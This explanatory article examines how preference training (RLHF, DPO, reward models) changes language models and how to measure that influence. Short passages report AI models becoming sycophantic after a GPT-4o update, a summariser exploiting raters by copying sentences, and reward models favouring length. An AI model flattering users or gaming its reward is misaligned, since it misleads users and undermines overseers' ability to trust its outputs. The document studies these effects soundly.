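# How Much Human Preference Ratings Change a Language Model: Measurement and Limits

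## How human ratings are turned into training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Developers turn it into an assistant through several rounds of training, some of which use human ratings. To give these ratings, people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Preference training means any training on such comparisons. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was first used on simulated robots and Atari games, then for summarising text, and by 2022 for general-purpose assistants. How much the ratings change a model depends on when they are used in this process and what else is used alongside them.

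### From base model to preference pair

In the first round, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the RLHF Book, a textbook on these methods, Nathan Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a 1961 convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later rounds, named Bush, gave the dates of his time in office and stopped. Both gave the right name, but the later rounds changed the form of the response. Ratings account for only part of that change, because another kind of training usually comes first.

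That other kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts, some from customers and some they had written themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers using about 13,000 training prompts. The answers come from people, as ratings do, but they give the model text to copy, while a rating only orders texts that already exist. Preference training starts from the model that SFT produces, which papers call the reference model.

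Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example prompt. Suppose the starting model writes two answers to it. Answer A has five short, concrete ideas, and answer B has three ideas and a paragraph of sympathy. A rater picks A, and the dataset gains one preference pair, consisting of the prompt, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected answer. The pair doesn't record whether the rater picked A for its number of ideas, its brevity or its tone. "Chosen" also means only that the rater judged A better than B. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that both answers may be wrong and the pair can still be useful.

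Developers collect pairs in different ways, so the same number of pairs can represent different amounts of rater input. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate observations, the model trained on them overfitted within a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. The raw number of pairs therefore overstates how much the raters contributed.

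For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two answers at every turn. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so the answer they rejected counts as the better one for training a harmless assistant. The interface also recorded how strongly a worker preferred an answer. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong they were.

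Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive, which can change even within one project. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful. OpenAI screened its contractors and wrote detailed guidance for each task. It asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when it collected training data, but asked similar raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

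### From pairs to a score

A rater's comparison ranks only the two answers shown, but training requires scores for answers that no rater has seen. RLHF gets these scores from a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the starting model by replacing the final layer, which predicts text, with one that outputs a score.

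The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal to the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

With a score gap of 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scored answer. The chance is 50% at a gap of 0, 88% at a gap of 2 and 95% at a gap of 3. The formula allows for disagreement among raters, since at a gap of 1 it predicts that 27 choices in 100 go to the lower-scored answer. Chess ratings follow the same curve, and Bai and colleagues convert one scale into the other at about 174 Elo points per unit of reward.

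The predicted choice between two answers to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer leaves all the predicted choices the same, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for one pair is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). In the career prompt example, where A is the chosen response, the loss is 0.69 if the untrained reward model gives A and B the same score. If training opens a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss falls to 0.31. A gap of 1 in favour of B would give a loss of 1.31. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns whatever features of the text help predict the choices.

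Bai and colleagues tested whether score gaps correspond to the predicted percentages, such as 73% for a gap of 1, by comparing predicted and actual choices on comparisons held back from training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the curve very well. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, as raters agreed with them more often than the scores implied. The test covers answers like those in the dataset, and Bai and colleagues found that it is no longer a reliable guide once training pushes scores far higher.

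### The RLHF objective

In the last stage, the starting model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The rater who preferred five concrete ideas influences the final model only through the reward model, and that influence extends to answers on quite different subjects.

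The quantity that training maximises has two parts:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The first part of the training objective rewards the model for writing answers that the reward model scores highly. The second part penalizes it for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which is measured in nats. To calculate the KL divergence, we take the ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, then average the natural logarithm of that ratio over answers the trained model writes.

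Suppose an answer has a reward of 2 and training has made it ten times as probable. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 and the net reward is 1.77. At β = 1, the penalty is 2.3 and the net reward is −0.3, so the same shift is no longer worthwhile. A developer can thus get a much altered model or a barely altered one from the same ratings and reward model by changing only β.

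The penalty for moving away from the starting model serves two purposes. First, a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since the highest score could otherwise go to a model that gives the same favoured answer every time. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the training objective, which continued some training on ordinary text, because RLHF had made the model worse at several standard language tests. The InstructGPT models that most people cite include this term, so their last stage of training did not rely on ratings alone.

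### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. In a model that maximises the RLHF objective exactly, an answer's reward determines how far its probability has risen or fallen against the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues read that relation backwards. Given any trained model, one can work out the reward it implies:

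implied reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The full expression has one more term, which is very hard to compute but is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the term cancels. This leaves a loss that developers can calculate from the two models' probabilities for the chosen and the rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss directly.

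Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, weighted by how badly the model currently orders the pair. The trained and starting models are identical at first, so the implied gap between the answers is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 if the gap is 1 in the right direction and rises to 0.73 if it is 1 in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weighting.

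With β = 0.1, an implied gap of 1 requires the odds of A against B to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If that change is spread evenly over two answers of a hundred tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), the probability of each token changes by only roughly 5%.

RLHF and DPO have the same goal mathematically if raters choose as Bradley-Terry predicts, but in practice they expose the model to different text. RLHF has the model write new answers and scores those, while standard DPO uses the recorded pairs. DPO did as well as RLHF or better in experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute starting model by training on the chosen answers alone, so the ratings have already influenced the baseline against which one would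 measure their effect.

### Labels from AI models and automatic checks

Neither method needs the labels to come from people, and often they do not. Bai and colleagues' dataset, known as HH-RLHF, holds human choices. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score all of them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Those scores yield about 340,000 pairs. People wrote the grading criteria, but no person compared the answers. A study that trains on UltraFeedback therefore measures the effect of GPT-4's preferences, even if it reports them as "human preferences".

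AI labels carry much of the same information as human ones, but the two are not identical. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's scores picked the human choice 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Adding human-labelled data raised the average to 71.0%. Much of that gain may be because the added data came from three of the four collections used in the test. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the human data made almost no difference (65.1% against 65.2%).

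Rewards can also come from automatic checks instead of human ratings. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward if they match. Lambert calls training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no rater or reward model, and a correct answer is rewarded whether or not anyone likes it.

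Checks can also produce preference pairs, so a preference pair doesn't always record a human preference. Lambert describes pairs in which the chosen answer is a correct solution and the rejected one is incorrect. In another example, the prompt is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The developer generates the chosen poem from the full request and the rejected poem from the request without the letter rule. In a data file, these pairs look the same as pairs rated by people.

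### The place of ratings in 2025 and 2026

Google's early reports describe a pipeline close to InstructGPT's. For the models in *Gemini* (2023), Google trained a reward model on human raters' comparisons of answers, then applied RLHF. *Gemma* (2024) adds that the reward function, trained on human preferences, followed the Bradley-Terry model, and that the developers used a large model as an automatic rater when tuning their settings.

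OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training models with SFT and then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. OpenAI did not publish the weight given to each signal. An update to GPT‑4o on April 25, 2025 added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which each rate one answer rather than comparing two as preference pairs do. The model became noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before the longer account, had described these clicks as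 a way to teach models how to apply the Model Spec.

Later documents confirm that some laboratories still use human ratings but give little information about how much the ratings matter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, without proportions. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's description of training does not include the number of comparisons or their weight relative to other signals.

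OpenAI has recently disclosed less about how it uses human ratings. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention human preference ratings. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a companion disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data from AI models, and data created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals. Ratings could belong to the first or last category, but they are not listed separately. The lack of a separate entry is not evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

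According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models "is unknown". Cost favours AI labels, since a small six-week contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000. Computing time is easier to find out about than data, and more of it is going to training with checked rewards. DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that made these rewards famous, used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for its base model, and the RLHF Book reports that this share has been growing across the field. However, GPU hours are a poor guide to how much a training stage changes a model. The same book notes that a few thousand SFT examples, which take very little computing time to train on, can change a model's behaviour substantially.

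## What it means for ratings to influence a model

The influence of ratings on a model is a difference between two models, one that has trained on the ratings and a comparison model that has not. For any behaviour that a developer can score, such as the share of answers that are polite,

influence on the behaviour = score after training on the ratings − score of the comparison model

Both models have to answer the same prompts with the same settings, or the measured difference will include effects other than those of the training. This difference reflects a whole set of ratings and doesn't show how much any single rating contributed. It also depends on the comparison model, and the usual choices give very different results.

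### Choosing the comparison model

Suppose a developer measures how often a model's answers are polite. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Polite answers | Influence when compared with this model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% | 60 points |
| Starting model, after SFT | 60% | 20 points |
| Control model, shuffled labels | 68% | 12 points |
| Control model, AI labels | 77% | 3 points |
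| Model trained on the real ratings | 80% | |

Comparing the final model with the base model measures how much all the later training changed politeness, which is 60 points. Of those, 40 came from training before the model was trained on any ratings. Comparing the final model with the model just before preference training isolates the 20 points that preference training added.

Some of those 20 points may not come from the raters' opinions, because preference training also exposes the model to thousands of new texts. A control model with shuffled labels trains on the same pairs, but the chosen answer in each pair is picked at random. It reaches 68%, so 12 of the points depend on what the raters said. The control model with AI labels tests whether the developer needed human raters. A gap of 3 points would mean that labels from GPT-4 or a similar judge would have had nearly the same effect,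 not that the human labels had little effect.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) reports a real experiment of this kind, but with test accuracy instead of politeness and an automatic score instead of raters. Gwak and Ritter paired correct solutions to old problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They labelled one solution in each pair as chosen, using a score based on how a model's uncertainty varies over the text. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 25.91% on four mathematics and science tests before this training, 27.78% after DPO on randomly labelled pairs, and 29.03% after DPO on the scored pairs.

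The influence is 3.12 points measured against the untrained model but 1.25 points (95% interval −0.90 to 3.47) measured against the random control. The 1.25 points aren't purely due to the labels, because the two models also trained on different texts. The scored pairs matched the highest-scoring solution with the lowest, while the control drew both solutions at random.

### What shuffled labels remove

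If a coin toss decides which answer is labeled better, a model minimizes its expected Bradley-Terry loss by scoring both answers equally. The average loss per pair is then 0.69. A score gap of 1 in either direction raises it to 0.81, because half the labels contradict the gap.

Training on ratings assigned by coin toss can still change a model, because the dataset is finite and the model can fit accidental patterns in the ratings. The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so both answers can become more or less probable together.

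The rated texts also affect the trained model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on that of the rejected ones. Shuffling the labels keeps every text in the dataset but marks about half of the better answers as "rejected". It therefore measures what the labels add to these particular pairs, and other pairs could give a different figure.

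Reward models trained on random labels score roughly the 50% expected from guessing. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), such a model picked the better answer 53.2% of the time on one benchmark and 45.2% on another. When only half of the labels were random, accuracy on the first benchmark was still 75.7%. A proper control has to randomise all the labels, because a random choice between two answers is right half the time and randomising only half of the labels leaves about three quarters of them correct.

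However, a reward model trained on noise can still consistently favor longer answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons. The resulting reward model was no better than chance at predicting held-out choices, but its scores rose with answer length (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.16 with clean labels). Wu then used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the clean labels rated the noise-trained model's picks no higher than random ones, although the noise-trained model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. A control model trained against such scores could well give longer answers than the starting model. In the invented example, a similar side effect could account for the 8 points between 60%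 and 68%.

### Change, label-dependent change and intended change

People use "influence" to mean three different things. The first is any difference between the trained model and the starting model. KL divergence measures the size of this difference but doesn't show which behaviours changed. The second is label-dependent change, where different labels would have produced a different model. The third is intended change, where the model moves in the direction the raters wanted. Showing intended change requires evidence from outside the training run, such as new comparisons or the instructions the raters received.

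Label-dependent change is easiest to see when developers train two models towards opposite preferences. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) used DPO to train two variants of Llama 3.2 3B, one to favour logic and consistency and the other to favour empathy and personal values. When interpreting indirect replies to questions, the original model classified 23.9% of the replies as unclear, the logic variant 2.7% and the empathy variant 72.4%. Scores on three tests of basic ability changed by at most 2.25 points, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the difference.

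The measured influence of the same training also depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this with a task about choosing between machines with uncertain payoffs. The original model picked the less-tested machine 74.3% of the time and the empathy variant 31.3%, a difference of 43 points. After an instruction to be logical, the figures were 78.6% and 66.3%, a difference of about 12 points.

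A change can depend entirely on the labels and still go against the raters' preferences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), an early study of language models trained on ratings, describes a coding error that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping only the reward would usually produce gibberish, but with both flipped, the model kept writing natural language. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that. By the shuffled-label test, this is a very large influence, because random labels would not steer a model specifically toward the text the raters liked least.

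### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning on mathematics provides the reverse case, a large change that doesn't depend on the labels. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on problems with known solutions. Automatic checks replaced raters, but the control works the same way. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 29.1 points from 49.4%. Rewarding answers at random, with a 50% chance for each, raised it by 21.4 points, so the correct rewards added only 7.7 points over the random control. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

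Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before training on random rewards, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right far more often than the others. After training, the share rose above 90%.

Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in scores under random rewards to clipping, a detail of the training algorithm GRPO. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average. But once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, clipping discards further pushes in that direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, below which only upward pushes count. The upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so on balance the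 token's probability rises. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, scores rose or fell by chance.

Other researchers dispute how much of the gain was real. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the source of the 0.85 token example, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems published after its release. The test had evidently leaked into the model's training text, and random rewards may have helped it retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers. When Wu and colleagues switched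 to newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

The baseline was also too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format. Shao and colleagues raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting. The same standard is reasonable for human ratings. If a one-line instruction makes the starting model as polite as the trained one, the ratings have changed the model's default behaviour without adding an ability.

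Leaked test problems don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on freshly generated problems, using snapshots of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. They trained two snapshots on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times. When the answers came from the later snapshot, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The prompt also affected the gains. One snapshot that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% after training on meaningless questions paired with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never got above 23% without the instruction.

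The mechanism is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and carries no useful signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Whichever explanation is right, the spread between runs makes influence harder to measure. In one of Mao and colleagues' set-ups, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best of the 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%. A single control run could therefore make the ratings look useless or decisive by chance, so a fair comparison needs the average of several control runs.

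### Ratings that agree with the model

Shao and colleagues also gave every answer the same reward, and the model did not change, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers.

Ratings can carry information about what raters prefer without changing the model. Suppose raters always prefer polite answers to rude ones, and the starting model never writes a rude one. The reward model learns this preference, but every answer the starting model writes gets the same credit for politeness. Politeness stays at 100%, and the measured influence is zero. The same reward model could change a ruder model a great deal.

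Ratings that favour what the model usually does can still change it. If 90% of its answers are polite, the odds of a polite answer are 9 to 1. Training that fully maximises the RLHF objective multiplies those odds by e^(reward gap / β), so a gap of 1 with β = 1 raises them to about 24 to 1, or 96% polite. Such ratings have no influence only when the model's answers don't vary in the trait.

### Win rates and what they hide

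The simplest measure of influence is a win rate. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from a comparison model, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, and 50% means no overall preference.

In its 2019 study, OpenAI trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. Each task used 5,000 human judgements of which of four samples was best. Raters preferred the tuned models to the original in 88% of comparisons for tone and 86% for description, which correspond to reward gaps of about 2.0 and 1.8 on the Bradley-Terry curve. The same people had provided the ratings used in training. Training therefore moved the models towards these raters' choices, but other readers might not share them.

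The summarisation half of the study shows how much a preference can leave unsaid. After 60,000 comparisons, the model summarised mostly by copying whole sentences from the source. OpenAI measured the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source, and its researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for accuracy. For news articles the results were:

| Model | Sentences not copied | Accurate summaries |
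| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 91.7% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on ratings | 2.5% | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT | 83.6% | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT, then trained on ratings | 69.6% | 20 of 30 |

The influence of ratings depends on what the model could already do before training on them. Training plain GPT-2 on ratings cut the share of original sentences by 89 points and increased the number of accurate summaries by 23. Training the SFT model on them cut the share by 14 points and added one accurate summary.

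Whether the copying was an intended change depends on whose intentions count. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. They even preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person, so judged by win rate, the copying would have been a success. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the raters, and suspected that those who wanted to work quickly were choosing whatever had been copied.

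A win rate also can't show whether the ratings were needed to achieve it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a rule about length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

For WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, the rule scored answers by length, with a target of 156 tokens. A 100-token answer, the starting model's average length, scored 0.64, and a 156-token answer scored 1. The model trained on this rule beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with ordinary RLHF. On a second dataset, with machine-generated preferences, the figures were 64% for the rule and 63% for RLHF. The judges were simulated raters built from OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these raters may themselves favour longer answers.

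The ratings may still have influenced the model despite this result. The reward model learned from them to favour length, and longer answers may contain more information. But a rule made without any input from raters did about as well. When Singhal and colleagues compared WebGPT answers of similar length, only 2% of RLHF's gain in reward remained. Length alone doesn't explain the rule's success, though. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts than the rule did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to earn its reward.

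The problem persists in newer models. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between answers from several models, including NVIDIA Instruct and a model trained by the AI system Astra. NVIDIA Instruct led by 93 rating points on the raw votes. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, it trailed by 7, effectively a tie. If readers liked the longer answers for their extra information, though, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement.

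## How far the model moves from its starting point

A win rate registers only the changes that a judge notices. KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty term of the RLHF objective, covers every change in the probabilities of a model's answers. For one prompt,

KL(trained ‖ starting) = sum over all answers of T × ln(T / S)

where T and S are the probabilities that the trained and the starting model give to an answer. The sum is 0 if the models agree on every answer and positive otherwise. Researchers usually report its average over a set of prompts. The order of the models matters, because swapping them gives a different number.

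### Estimating the distance from sampled answers

Nobody can compute this sum directly because a language model can write infinitely many answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual estimate, which averages ln(T / S) over a sample of the trained model's answers. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true distance is never negative.

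Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each 50%, and the trained model gives A 88% and B 12%. Each A sampled from the trained model contributes ln(0.88 / 0.5), or 0.57, and each B contributes −1.43. Over many answers the average approaches 0.33 nats, but a sample of one A and two Bs averages −0.76.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by working token by token. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens. At each position in a sampled answer, they calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and add the results. This estimate has the same average as the simple one and never a higher variance. A popular alternative, proposed by Schulman in 2020, adds a correction that prevents negative estimates. When Amini and colleagues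 tried this estimator on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews, the estimator's variance could grow without limit. A small difference between two reported distances may therefore be sampling noise.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows how far a given set of rewards should move a model. For one prompt, with r as an answer's reward, training maximises

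sum over all answers of T × (r − β × ln(T / S))

Since r equals β × ln(e^(r/β)), the expression in brackets is the same as −β × ln(T / (S × e^(r/β))). The products S × e^(r/β) do not generally add up to 1, so dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper set of probabilities. With T* as the name for those probabilities, the objective becomes

β × ln(Z) − β × KL(T ‖ T*)

Training can't affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and reaches 0 only when T equals T*, so the best possible model gives each answer the probability

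T* = S × e^(r/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving this formula for r gives the implied reward in DPO.

If a prompt has two answers, the reward for answer A is 1 higher than for answer B, and β = 0.5, then the odds of A against B grow by a factor of e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, whatever the starting model.

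| Starting probability of A | Optimal probability of A | KL from the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 88% | 0.33 nats |
| 1% | 7% | 0.08 nats |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.006 nats |

The same ratings raise A's probability by 38 percentage points where the starting model is undecided, but by only 6 where it strongly favours the other answer. Raising A from 1% to 50% requires a 99-fold increase in its odds. With the same reward gap, β has to be lowered to about 0.22, which moves the model 1.6 nats from its starting point. An answer that starts at a probability of exactly 0 stays at 0 under any reward.

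In practice, training may not reach even 7%. The reward model can score only what the language model writes, and an answer with a 1% probability appears about once in a hundred attempts. Ratings that contradict the starting model are therefore at a double disadvantage, which SFT on examples of the rare answer can remove before preference training begins.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model any further. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. The distribution of these selected answers differs from the starting model's, and the KL divergence between the two is a useful reference point for judging how far trained models have moved.

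Suppose no two answers have the same reward, and rank them from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If every single answer is rare, an ordinary answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n lands at rank u with density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 64, it is 3.17 nats, and each further doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats.

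Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the good output's probability approaches 100% and the formula's value keeps rising, but the KL divergence never exceeds ln(2), or about 0.69 nats. The formula is close to the actual divergence when each answer's probability is far below 1/n² (1 in 256 for n = 16), which is usually true of long answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

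Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n answers beats an ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, measured by the reward used to select it. For n = 16 the limit is 94%, so a model can win nearly every comparison with its starting point after moving under 2 nats from it.

The KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two models. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for both orders, and puts the reverse distance, from the starting model to best-of-n, at up to n − 1 − ln(n). For n = 16 that bound is 12.2 nats. It is this large because the starting model often writes poor answers that the selection almost never picks. If a paper reports a "KL of 10" without the order, the reader can't tell whether the shift was modest or large.

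### Which tokens change

A distance of 2 nats over a 200-token answer averages 0.01 nats per token, but a few tokens may account for most of the total. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) measured how the change was spread across tokens in Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The rewards came from automatic checks rather than human ratings.

At each position in the trained model's answers, the team gave both models the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure is the mean of each model's KL divergence from the average of the two distributions. Unlike KL, it is the same in both directions, and it never exceeds 0.69. A version trained with SimpleRL, a fairly restrained recipe, had almost no divergence at more than 98% of positions. With DAPO, which has no KL penalty and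 looser limits on each update, the share of positions with almost no divergence was still above 83%. SFT on the same model changed many more positions.

The average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose a little at the end. The Qwen team links the early peak to choosing an approach to the problem, and the late rise to formatting the final answer and deciding to stop. But individual answers varied widely, and some had large changes halfway through.

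To test whether these few positions mattered, the team let one model write and replaced its token with the other model's wherever the two diverged strongly. The untrained model alone solved about 8% of the 2024 AIME problems. With an average of 38 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL model, under 4% of the text, it solved 25%, matching the SimpleRL model's own score. Putting 29 of the untrained model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL model's answers brought the score back down to 8%. The DAPO model solved about 45%, and it took 280 tokens per answer to reproduce this larger gain and 173 to erase it.

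Most of the changed choices were tokens that the starting model already ranked highly. At the strongly divergent positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which training multiplies existing probabilities and so can't make an answer possible if its starting probability was zero. But human ratings might produce a different pattern. A preference for a warmer tone could change the wording of every sentence, while a mathematical solution often depends on a few decisions.

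### How many parameters change

A model calculates its probabilities from billions of stored numbers called parameters, or weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted how many weights changed in published models. Across ten models and seven training methods, including DPO, only about 5% to 30% of the weights changed. DPO changed 19% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B and 5% in the larger Tülu 3 70B. SFT changed 85% to 94%.

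Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run, this time updating only the weights that had changed before. The new model had almost the same weights as the model from the first run and did slightly better on five tests, averaging 41.9% against 40.3%. The frozen weights had evidently contributed little. But preference training doesn't always change so few weights. DPO on answers unlike those the model would write itself changed about 93% of them.

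Rounding explains much of the result. Developers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only two or three significant digits. A weight's stored value changes only if an update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.02 needs a change of about 0.00008, but a typical step in reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights received a signal to change at each step, but about 99% kept the same rounded value. The training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, so small steps can add up and later change the rounded value.

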